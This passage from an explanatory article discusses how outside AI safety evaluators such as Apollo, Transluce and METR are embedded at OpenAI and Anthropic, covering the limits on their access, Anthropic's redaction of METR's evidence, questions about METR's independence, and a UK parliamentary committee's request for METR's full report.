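| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside the company | Plans to publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Some of these terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI may not redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce takes no payment and will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce's public report will leave out the models that only OpenAI's staff use, although Apollo's argument about early risks implies that those models matter most.

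The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

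METR's first reports from inside Anthropic show that access makes outside review more useful and that secrecy limits it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing this disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe which evidence was missing, but readers could not check most of the reasoning.

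Trust in the conclusions then depends on trust in METR. Before the programme began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not deserve that much trust. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with staff from some AI companies, and some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

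Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. American bank examiners keep their reports confidential too, but the regulators they work for can order a bank to change its practices. METR cannot give Anthropic such orders, so its influence depends largely on what it can publish, and redactions reduce that influence more than they would reduce a bank examiner's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the approach "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on companies' decisions.

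The programmes are too new to show whether they make models safer, and Anthropic has already lost some trust over the redactions. The British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked the company for METR's full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would let the committee examine METR's evidence without giving it to competitors, although its members would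 probably need expert advisers to judge it.
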